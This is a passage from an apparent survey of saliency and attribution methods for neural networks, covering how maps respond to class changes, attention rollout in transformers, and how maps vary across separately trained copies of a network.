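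The two filters are exact opposites, yet both maps mark the same edge. Someone who saw only the absolute values might conclude that both networks had learned to detect the edge.

Some edges don't appear in the map. With the first filter, no output changes sign unless the brightness rises by more than 50%, so a step from 1 to 1.1 would leave the map flat. A filter with only positive weights would show no edges, since its output is positive wherever the image is not black.

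The derivation also depends on adding the outputs with equal weight. In the random network that Nie and colleagues analysed, the layer above the filters had random positive and negative weights, and the gradient was noise. If all those weights were 1, no signal would be negative and the gradient would equal the Guided Backpropagation map. With enough filters, an ordinary gradient would then reproduce the photograph too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to stacks of convolutional layers, but they don't prove it.

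A map like this can still contain information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomly initialised convolutional networks, fitted to a single picture, removed its noise or filled in its missing parts. The architecture thus acts as a prior, a built-in assumption about what images look like. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, Guided Backpropagation produced a picture of the cat for an untrained convolutional network and noise for an untrained fully connected one.

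### Whether the arguments apply to transformers

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied the method to networks that answer questions about images, and notes that it gives the ordinary gradient for the language part of these networks because that part has no ReLUs. Many vision transformers use GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU. If the software alters only ReLUs, the method also gives the ordinary gradient for these models, and the explanation based on rebuilding the image no longer applies.

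The rank-one argument applies most directly to attention rollout, which multiplies non-negative matrices whose rows each sum to 1. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measures how close the product is to rank one using the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the total absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows. Each row of the product is one token's map of the input. If κ is close to zero, every token has nearly the same map, and further layers can only mix these similar rows.

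Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed κ for three sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. For rollouts averaged over 512 images, κ was 0.093 in the smallest version and 0.0022 in the largest, which has 24 layers. Averaging over images lowers κ, but the largest version's mean for single images was still at most 0.065. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) also found that products of attention matrices from trained transformers approach rank one with depth, and notes that skip connections help prevent this.

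The transformer itself keeps the differences between patches. DINOv2's patch features are good enough to outline objects and estimate depth at each pixel, which would be impossible if all patches had become alike. Rola attributes the discrepancy to the parts of the model that rollout omits, such as the weights that transform each token's content and the layers between the attention steps.

Rollout can respond to training even when it is close to rank one, because attention in the earlier layers determines the common row. Biccari and colleagues found different row profiles in trained and untrained transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They caution that a rank-one form alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

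It is less clear whether LRP converges in transformers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that extends Deep Taylor Decomposition to attention layers and skip connections. *HiLRP* (2026) lists special rules that another version of LRP uses for the softmax, products of activations and normalisation. These rules differ from the z⁺ rule, so the theorem does not automatically cover them. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence only in convolutional networks.

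Multiplying by the input can affect maps for any architecture, but the effect depends on what the method multiplies. It left no visible pattern in the text transformer that Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested. But if a method multiplies a vision transformer's gradient by pixel values, the photograph can show through in the map, as it does for a convolutional network. This may partly explain why the Integrated Gradients maps that Angelakis compared before and after full randomisation still shared more than twice as many top patches as expected by chance.

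The edge derivation does not apply directly to a standard vision transformer. The transformer applies the same weights to every patch, but the patches do not overlap and no ReLU immediately follows. Its architecture can still produce a pattern in the saliency map, but the pattern reflects the grid of patches rather than edges.

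## Do maps change when the input or the explained class changes?

An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 logits for each photograph, and an attribution method can make a map for any of them. Researchers can therefore test a method without changing the network's weights, by changing either the explained class or the photograph and keeping the other fixed. With nearly every method, the map changes when the photograph does, but with several, it hardly changes when the class does.

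### Changing the input

A saliency map almost always changes when the photograph changes, but this is weak evidence that the map explains the network, because an edge detector's output also changes with every photograph. The change in the map is informative only when compared with the change in the prediction, as in the rules of Daroya and colleagues.

Maps can also change too much. Max-sensitivity is the largest distance a map moves when the input changes by at most a small amount r:

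max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, x + δ) − Φ(f, x)‖

A high value is usually a fault, but either the method or the network can cause it. For f(x) = ReLU(x), the slope is 1 at x = 0.01 and 0 at x = −0.01, although the output differs by only 0.01. The gradient map jumps because the function itself has a kink at x = 0.

How well a method handles changes to the input is weak evidence of how well it handles changes to the explained class. Guided Backpropagation correctly gave identical maps for the two digit networks with different pixel encodings in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, but it does very badly when the class changes.

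### One image, two classes

The class test computes maps for two classes on the same image and measures how similar they are. The edges in the image and the pattern of active neurons are the same for both classes, so a method that mostly reproduces these will give nearly the same map for both. Plain attention rollout always fails this test because it doesn't use the logits, so its map can't depend on the class.

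Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran an early version of this test in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They treat the backward pass as a function of the neuron it starts from and a record of which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window. Using AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, they kept the record from one photograph and started the pass from the most active neuron, then a random one, then a random positive mixture of all neurons. The maps barely differed, especially when the pass started from the logits. This was true for the gradient, DeconvNet and a hybrid that resembles Guided Backpropagation.

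A map can show where an object is without explaining a class. Mahendran and Vedaldi used gradient maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 photographs. The average IoU with the correct outlines was 57%, compared with 46% for a fixed blob. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the network's 1,000 classes, so many of the objects had no corresponding logit. Their comparison between neurons was less thorough because it relied on looking at a few example maps.

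Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, also found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) change little with the class being explained. On three convolutional networks, the maps for the three most likely classes were almost identical to one another and to a single map for ten randomly chosen classes together. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals whichever of the two classes it was explaining.

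Gu and colleagues attribute this to the record of active ReLUs and pooling positions, which is the same for every class. That can't be the whole reason, because the record determines which paths through the network are open, but the weights at the top of those paths still differ between classes. Even in a linear model, which has no ReLUs, classes with different weights get different gradient maps. The z⁺ rule, which Gu and colleagues used in every layer with weights except the first, is a better explanation. Choosing another class only changes the relevance vector at the top, and Sixt and colleagues showed that the layers below turn almost any such vector into the same pattern.

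### The most and least likely classes

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the maps for two different classes are. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, they computed VGG-16 maps for the classes with the highest and lowest predicted probability, then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps. In one example, the most likely class was a corgi and the least likely was a black widow spider.

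Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backpropagation had correlations close to 1 at every layer, while Grad-CAM and the gradient with its channels summed had negative correlations. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) repeated the test with Pearson correlation on two datasets and two networks. Grad-CAM, RISE and occlusion scored near zero or below. Guided Backpropagation was again the worst, and its maps for "cat" and "bed" were almost identical.

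A negative correlation between the two maps can be correct. A network may well have learned that fur counts against "spider", in which case the maps should have opposite signs. Rebuffi and colleagues explain the negative values in this way, but they still regard a correlation of zero as ideal, because the least likely class is not in the photograph and its map should be uninformative.

Their remedy, meta-saliency, takes one small training step towards the class in question before computing the map. This brought the correlation closer to zero for nearly all methods. However, the step changes the weights, so the map describes a slightly different network from the one in use.

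### The two most likely classes

Users are more likely to ask why a network chose one plausible class over another than why it rejected an implausible one. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, therefore compared the maps of the two most likely classes by measuring the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed that its median overlap was below 50%. This test ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares the ranks above and below that value.

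Williamson and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on up to 1,000 correctly classified images per network. The table gives the ImageNet results, with CASE, their own method, in the last row. DenseNet appears twice because they tried two of its layers.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
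| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The test is lenient, because a method can pass with almost 50% overlap between the top pixels of its maps, while two unrelated maps would share only about 5%. Grad-CAM's p-values on ResNet and VGG were 1, which means its overlap was mostly above 50%.

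This result need not conflict with the negative correlation that Rebuffi and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, because the two tests compare different pairs of classes. The two most likely classes are harder to separate, for example in ResNet, which averages each of its last feature maps over the image and computes the logits from these averages. Before the final ReLU, the scores in a Grad-CAM map therefore sum to the logit minus a bias. The two most likely classes both have high logits, so both maps usually have large positive sums, and in a photograph of one object these sums will tend to come from the same part of the image.

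Whether DenseNet passes depends on the layer. Williamson and colleagues attribute its pass to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) were active in the last convolutional layer, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But that layer of DenseNet-201 has only 32 channels, so a low count does not show that it is sparse. Those 32 are a sixtieth of the 1,920 channels the classifier uses. Grad-CAM failed at the final normalisation layer, which contains all 1,920, so its maps of the last convolution may differ between classes only because they leave out most of the evidence. Five retrainings on CIFAR-100 gave the same passes, so a lucky seed does not explain them, but the omitted channels still could.

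### Removing what the classes share

CASE changes the gradient before making the map. Let γ be the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the last feature maps, and let c be the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. CASE removes the part of γ that points in the direction of c:

γ − (γ·c / ‖c‖²) × c

CASE then multiplies the result by the feature maps and applies a ReLU, much as Grad-CAM does. Suppose a network recognises a tiger shark by its fins and stripes, with a gradient of (3, 1), and the average gradient for similar sharks is (2, 0). CASE subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1), so only the stripes remain. But fins also favour the tiger shark, because they raise its logit by 3 and the others' by only 2. Subtracting the average gradient from the tiger shark's would have kept this evidence and given (1, 1).

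CASE passed on all four networks with p < 0.0001. Because it deletes what similar classes share, a lower overlap is almost guaranteed, so showing that its maps are correct requires a different test. Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better. On ResNet and DenseNet, CASE did not differ significantly from any other method. On ConvNeXt, it beat Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On VGG, the fall was 0.132 for CASE, 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. The paper's text says that Grad-CAM++ also did better than CASE on VGG, but the fall it reports for Grad-CAM++ is smaller, at 0.102.

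Gu and colleagues covered each image at the highest-scoring spot in its VGG-16 map and measured how much the correct class's activation fell. Guided Backpropagation, the method least sensitive to the class, caused the largest fall, 0.448, compared with 0.371 for LRP and at most 0.391 for their own contrastive version of LRP. This test cannot show whether a map separates two classes, because removing the object lowers the activation of both.

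A better test measures how the balance between the two classes shifts. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the target class's map. For most gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the probability instead of the logit. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments on a VGG-16 that identifies 200 bird species. They used images where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%, and blurred everything except the regions that the map marked as supporting that species. The second species' average share of the two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the contrastive version.

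That is a large difference, though Eriksson and colleagues point out that a method based on the probability should be expected to do well on a test of the probability. The advantage for the top class nearly disappeared when that class's probability was close to 1. Most Grad-CAM maps made no sense for the vision transformers they tested, but in one example, attention rollout weighted by gradients highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for another.

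### Competition between labels

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* makes the classes compete for each pixel. The paper starts from gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3. The 3 was visible in the map for every label, and the maps for "5" and "7" gave positive scores to strokes that those digits would share with a 3. Each score acts as a vote for its map's label, and the votes are roughly comparable across labels because the scores in each map approximately sum to that label's logit, up to a scaling factor.

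A label keeps a positive score only if no other label gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. All its other scores become zero. With two classes and three pixels, this works as follows:

| | Score for A | Score for B | A after competition | B after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
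| Sum | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The network predicts A because A's logit is 6 and B's is 3. Pixels 1 and 2 support both classes, so each stays only in the map of the class it supports more. Pixel 3 supports A and opposes B, so it stays in both maps.

After competition, the scores no longer sum to the logits, and some evidence is missing. Subtracting B's original scores from A's gives (2, −2, 3), which sums to the difference between the logits. The −2 means that pixel 2 counts against choosing A over B, but A's map after competition has a zero there.

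Competition removes the outline of the photograph after randomisation and so passes the randomisation test, but this result depends largely on the number of labels. If 1,000 labels give a pixel independent random scores, each label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest score and the same chance of giving the lowest. About 0.2% of the pixels in each label's map therefore survive, which leaves the map almost blank. With two labels and scores that are equally likely to be positive or negative, about 75% would survive.

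### When two classes should share a map

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the logits, which *DiffGradCAM* (2025) uses as the quantity to explain. If the gradient times input map for A over B is (2, −2, 3), the map for B over A must be (−2, 2, −3). Both classes depend on the same pixels to the same extent, with opposite signs. Taking absolute values gives (2, 2, 3) for both, so an experimenter who compares absolute values would wrongly conclude that the method is insensitive to the class. If a ReLU removes the negative scores instead, the maps become (2, 0, 3) and (0, 2, 0), which do not overlap.

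Eriksson and colleagues saw this in practice. Ordinary maps for the two most likely bird classes were similar, but subtracting the strongest rival's map from each gave exact opposites. *Finer-CAM* (2025) explains the difference between the logits of two similar classes. It notes that subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps gives a different result, because the ReLU has already removed the negative scores.

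Classes can also depend on different features in the same place. appliedAI's *Towards relatable explainable AI* gives the example of an emotion-recognition network whose maps might highlight the eyes and mouth for every emotion. Smiles and frowns both involve the mouth, so the maps may correctly show which regions the network uses. But they do not show what the network detected there, so the user cannot learn from them why it predicted "happy".

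Two maps may share a part that has no effect on the model's choice of class, such as the arbitrary function that Srinivas and Fleuret add to every logit. Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes this part, but competition between labels does not. If such a function lowers both scores for pixel 1 by 2, from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, both classes keep the pixel, which B had lost before.

When a photograph shows one dog and the top two classes are both breeds of terrier, high overlap between their maps is weak evidence against a method. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones, but their test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair. Photographs with a separate object for each class make a fairer test. When Gu and colleagues subtracted a "non-zebra" map from the "zebra" map, only the zebra remained, and the same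 procedure isolated the elephant. The LRP maps did contain information about the class, but the differences between them were too small to see.

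## Do separately trained copies of one network get different maps?

Most attribution methods produce different maps for separately trained copies of one network. Two copies can be equally accurate and give a photograph the same label, yet their saliency maps can highlight different parts of it. How much the maps differ depends on the method, the level of detail in the map and the measure of similarity. Researchers disagree about whether the copies use different features or the methods magnify small differences between them.

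### Telling the copies apart

Watson and colleagues trained several kinds of model to recognise MNIST digits and a DenseNet-121 to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They retrained each model with a different seed, order of training images or dropout rate. They then computed maps with SHAP or Integrated Gradients and measured their consistency. A consistency of 1 means that a simple classifier cannot identify which copy a map came from, and 0 means that it always can.

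| Model | Images | Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 99.4% | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% | 0.33 |
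| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | SHAP | 80.8% | 0.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7% | 0.17 |

The copies of ResNet18 were almost perfectly accurate, yet a classifier could still tell their maps apart perfectly. Overfitting by the classifier is unlikely to explain this, because MNIST has 10,000 test images of only 784 pixels each. X-rays have far more pixels, so overfitting could have lowered the measured consistency of DenseNet-121.

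DenseNet-121 may have scored higher than the digit networks because its copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed had less influence on them. Some of the differences between the copies' maps were in the lungs and heart, and others were in the background. Watson and colleagues consider both kinds worrying. The background differences suggest that each copy learned its own accidental correlations, and the differences in the organs suggest that no copy learned all the relevant signs of disease.

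A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum and the random choices have little influence on the result. The classifier could hardly distinguish the SVMs' maps, although the SVMs themselves differed slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy.

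### Signal and noise in thirty copies

Separability can be high even if the maps differ only slightly, so it does not show how much of a map would stay the same after retraining. Woerl and colleagues measured that amount with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They trained 30 copies each of VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the average SNR on Imagenette. A value below 1 means the variation between copies is larger than the average map.

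| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

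Only Grad-CAM had an SNR above 1. The gradient maps of ResNet18 had an SNR of 0.59, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between the maps of two copies, although the copies' accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%. For a photograph of a golf ball, which Woerl and colleagues picked by hand for its variability, the area highlighted by a single copy's map had almost no overlap with the average map. SNR was not related to how well the network predicted an image.

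Grad-CAM leads partly because its scores are never negative. Random scores average out to zero over many copies if they are equally likely to be positive or negative, but not if they are never negative. For example, random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so their SNR is 1.7 even though the maps have nothing in common. If the random scores come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the SNR is 0.68. Grad-CAM's SNR of 1.37 on VGG19 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that separately trained copies get similar maps.

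The rest of the lead seems real. SSIM ranked the methods similarly, and Woerl and colleagues could see that the top-layer maps varied less. But for a 128 × 128 pixel Imagenette image, the last layer of ResNet18 is only a 4 × 4 grid, so these maps cannot show small shifts. Even so, the Grad-CAM maps of some copies differed enough to suggest different interpretations of the same photograph.

SHAP had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that closely follows the features a model uses may also show more of the influence of the model's starting weights. But they define attribution methods as deterministic, whereas SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad usually draw random samples, so some of the variation in these methods' maps may come from sampling. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have no random steps, so variation in their maps must come from the networks.

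Woerl and colleagues also trained 20 copies each of many small networks on Fashion MNIST to find out which features of an architecture affect the SNR. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128. The SNR rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as it would if the map averaged over many paths through the network. Deeper networks had a lower SNR. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling reduced it sharply, and the simplest linear networks had by far the highest SNR.

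### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), published in a journal in 2021 as *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues compared how saliency maps change with retraining and with a change of architecture. They trained two copies of Inception v3 and one DenseNet-121 on each of two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and the other for pneumothorax (air around the lung). All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The table gives the average SSIM between maps for two of the eight methods, the one with the most similar maps and one of those with the least similar.

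| Method and dataset | Two copies of Inception v3 | Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 |

For XRAI on pneumonia, retraining lowered SSIM from 1 to 0.836, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.082. Retraining accounted for about two thirds of the total drop for XRAI and almost 90% for SmoothGrad. Someone who compared only the two architectures might have attributed the whole difference to architecture. But each figure comes from a single pair of networks, so another pair could give a different result. On the pneumothorax images, SmoothGrad maps were slightly more alike across architectures than across retrained copies of one network.

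Part of the high agreement between XRAI's maps for different copies probably has nothing to do with what the copies learned. XRAI divides the image into segments based on its colours and edges, then adds up the Integrated Gradients scores in each, so the segment boundaries are the same for every network. XRAI also failed the randomisation test on both datasets: its maps before and after full randomisation were more alike than its maps of two different X-rays. Guided Grad-CAM also had an SSIM above 0.5 between copies on both datasets, but it passed this version of the randomisation test.

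Arun and colleagues counted an SSIM below 0.5 as a failure because 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1. But the SSIM of unrelated maps depends on the saliency method, so this threshold is arbitrary. They also compared the maps with the output of networks trained to mark the diseased area. The outputs of two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax. This is a demanding standard, since these networks learned from outlines drawn by experts, while the classifiers learned only whether the disease was present. Large blank areas in the outlines may also have raised the score.

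The ranking of methods changes with the measure here too. A shorter first version of the study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM maps were the most similar across architectures.

Other medical studies found similar variation. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained five copies each of four architectures to detect glaucoma in retinal photographs (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023). The median correlation between the copies' maps was between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and Inception v3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Each copy was trained without a different fifth of the training images, so differences in the data may explain some of the variation.

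*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained a network on chest X-rays five times, changing only the starting weights. The overlap between the peaks of the saliency maps and the regions experts had marked varied substantially from run to run. A team that tested only one copy could therefore find its maps unusually good or bad by chance.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

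Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tried to separate the effects of the three main random choices. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the data order, only the random dropout choices, or all three. They used fully connected networks for three tabular datasets and a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, with a tolerance of 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

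They compared two networks' maps only for inputs that both networks gave the same label, so disagreement about the label can't explain differences between the maps. On CIFAR-10, at least two of the selected networks disagreed about as many as half of the test images. They measured how much the two maps' top-scoring features overlapped, for maps made with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation.

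On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than varying the data order or dropout. Varying all three together had about the same effect as varying the starting weights alone. On images, the effects of the three differed much less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic features whatever their starting weights, but the architecture and the type of data changed together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference.

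The expected overlap of two unrelated maps is 10% both on CIFAR-10 and in a small table, so they are wrong to suggest that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% contains about 307 values there and only a few in the table. A larger map only makes the overlap vary less around 10%.

Woerl and colleagues ran a similar test on ResNet18 gradient maps. Giving every copy the same starting weights raised the SNR from 0.694 to 0.830, which means the expected cosine similarity between two copies' maps rose only from about 0.33 to 0.41. If the average map stayed about the same size, fixing the starting weights removed about 30% of the variance between copies. In another of their experiments, changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also raised the SNR, from 0.59 to 0.79.

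Watson and colleagues found no clear ranking of the sources of randomness. For the small convolutional network, the consistency was 0.05 when the data order varied, 0.06 when the seed varied and 0.09 when the dropout rate varied. For ResNet18, it was zero for both the seed and the order. But separability is a poor measure for this comparison, because once the classifier can tell almost every pair of copies apart, a source of randomness that causes even larger differences cannot raise the score much further.

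The effects of data order and seed were easier to rank for DenseNet-121, and the ranking was the opposite of what Apicella and colleagues found for tabular data. With Integrated Gradients, consistency was 0.12 when the data order varied and 0.20 when the seed varied. The pretrained weights may again be the reason, since a seed that sets few of the starting weights should matter less. With only a handful of copies, the difference could also be due to chance.

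The three studies are compatible if starting weights matter most for small fully connected networks and only somewhat more than the other choices for image networks. Summers and Dinneen's results are consistent with this, because their image networks disagreed about roughly the same share of test images whichever source of randomness varied. So fixing the starting weights is not enough to make the maps from separate training runs of an image network match.

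### Patterns that survive retraining

Some summaries of many maps are much more stable than the individual maps. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned two text transformers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, from ten seeds each. They recorded the position of the highest-scoring word in every text. They then compared the distribution of these positions between seeds using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

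In one set of experiments, the texts were meaningless strings of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so the models had nothing to learn. The average distance between seeds was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. In another experiment, the models learned almost perfectly to recognise whether a three-sentence text described a cause and its effect. There, the distance between seeds for the position of the top-scoring sentence was only 0.03 to 0.15, and LIME was the most consistent method.

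Copies plausibly agree more when the data contain a clear signal, but Kamp and colleagues note that the second task had only three possible positions, which also tends to reduce the distance. The measure also compares frequencies over the whole dataset, not maps of the same text. If one copy favoured the first sentence in text A and the last in text B, and another did the reverse, they would disagree about both texts but still have a distance of zero.

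*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of stability to detect shortcuts, which are accidental clues that a network relies on instead of the intended ones. Its method, OSCAR, divides every image into regions, averages the saliency scores in each region and ranks the regions. The median rank of each region over all test images gives a profile of which regions tend to be most salient for the network.

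In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs in which almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men. They compared its profile with that of a network that predicts gender, after removing what both shared with a hair classifier trained on more balanced data. The remaining correlation was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for Inception v3, which suggests that the hair classifiers used the same regions as the gender classifiers. The researchers got similar correlations when they retrained the networks from other seeds, and they report a similar result for a vision transformer over 100 seeds.

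Averaging over a region smooths out noise in individual pixels, ranking removes differences in scale, and the median over 1,000 photographs removes much of what is specific to one image. The shortcut was also very strong, because only 50 of the 10,000 training photographs contradicted it. The stability therefore shows that the copies learned the same broad pattern, but not that their maps of any one person would match. For some architectures, it also depended on the method, with VGG16 giving more stable correlations under layer-wise relevance propagation and MobileNetV3 under Grad-CAM.

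### Do the copies use different features?

Watson and colleagues attribute the differences between maps to the networks themselves. They argue that if the explanations are faithful, the copies must have learned different features. This is quite possible whenever an image contains more than one useful clue. Suppose two features always have the same value in the training data, and a linear model needs weights that add up to 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same predictions on all the data, so we can't tell from accuracy which of them a copy has learned. Their gradient maps differ, correctly reflecting the different weights.

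This example also helps to explain why the SVM's maps are consistent. SVM training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty pushes every run towards the even split. The maps agree because of this penalty, so their agreement does not show that both features cause the outcome. The convex models show that maps can be stable when training always leads to nearly the same function, but not whether the large differences between networks' maps come from equally large differences between their functions.

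A method could also turn a tiny difference into a large one. Compare these two functions:

f(x) = x

f′(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The outputs of f and f′ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of f is always 1 and the slope of f′ ranges from −9 to 11. Two copies of a network could likewise have different gradient maps even if they responded almost identically to every visible change in the image. Woerl and colleagues write that their results are consistent both with this kind of amplification of small differences and with training that ends in different solutions.

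Small ripples do not seem to be the main cause, because averaging the slopes helps much less in real networks than in the example. There, averaging with Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 nearly removes the difference, giving 1 for f and about 1.01 for f′. In the experiments with 30 copies, Integrated Gradients raised the SNR of ResNet18 on Imagenette only from 0.59 to 0.70, and adding SmoothGrad did not raise it further. Replacing the ReLUs in VGG19 with a smooth function made no qualitative difference, so the kinks in ReLU networks are not the main problem.

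Occlusion provides further evidence because it does not use gradients, and Apicella and colleagues found the same trends with both methods. When the copies' occlusion maps differ, the copies respond differently to covering the same part of the input. But covered images are unnatural, and Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

Watson and colleagues' own checks are less convincing. They measured infidelity, which tests whether a map Φ predicts how the output responds to a change δ in the input:

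average of (δ·Φ(f, x) − [f(x) − f(x − δ)])²

Across architectures, consistency correlated at 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with max-sensitivity. The paper takes these weak correlations to mean that explanation quality does not account for the inconsistency. Taken at face value, the first correlation means that more consistent maps were slightly less faithful, the opposite of what we would expect if unfaithful maps caused the inconsistency. But infidelity also depends on the scale of a model's outputs, so it is hard to compare across architectures. The second correlation fits the amplification theory, because maps that changed less when the input changed slightly were slightly more consistent.

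They also compared the layers of networks trained with different seeds and found that the final layers were similar but the convolutional layers were not. This is weak evidence about the maps, because networks with different internal layers can still compute the same function. A more direct check would use each copy's map to predict the responses of both copies. If each map predicted its own copy's responses clearly better than the other copy's, the difference between the maps would reflect a real difference between the networks.

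On balance, the evidence suggests that the copies really do differ and that the gradient somewhat amplifies the differences. But a difference in how two copies respond may not matter for their predictions, especially if the image contains several clues that are each enough for the prediction.

### Averaging the maps

A researcher who wants to learn about the data rather than about one network can average the maps of many copies. If the copies' deviations from the average are independent, the noise in the average of n maps shrinks in proportion to 1/√n:

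SNR of the average = √n × SNR of one map

Averaging the maps from 30 copies multiplies the SNR by about 5.5, and averaging 50 multiplies it by about 7. With 30 copies, even SHAP on ResNet101 would go from 0.33 to 1.8. Each further halving of the noise takes four times as many copies. Reaching an SNR of 5 with ResNet18 gradient maps would take about 72 copies.

Woerl and colleagues could train this many networks on a single desktop computer because their images and datasets were small, but 30 training runs may be impractical for a large network. They suggest top-layer Grad-CAM as the least affected alternative, but warn that its remaining variation could matter in critical applications. A small ensemble is not enough, since three copies raise the SNR by a factor of only 1.7, and the ensemble of three DenseNet-121s that Watson and colleagues tested was hardly more consistent than a single one.

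For some methods, the average map is an exact explanation of a different model. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

(1/n) × Σᵢ ∇Sᵢ = ∇[(1/n) × Σᵢ Sᵢ]

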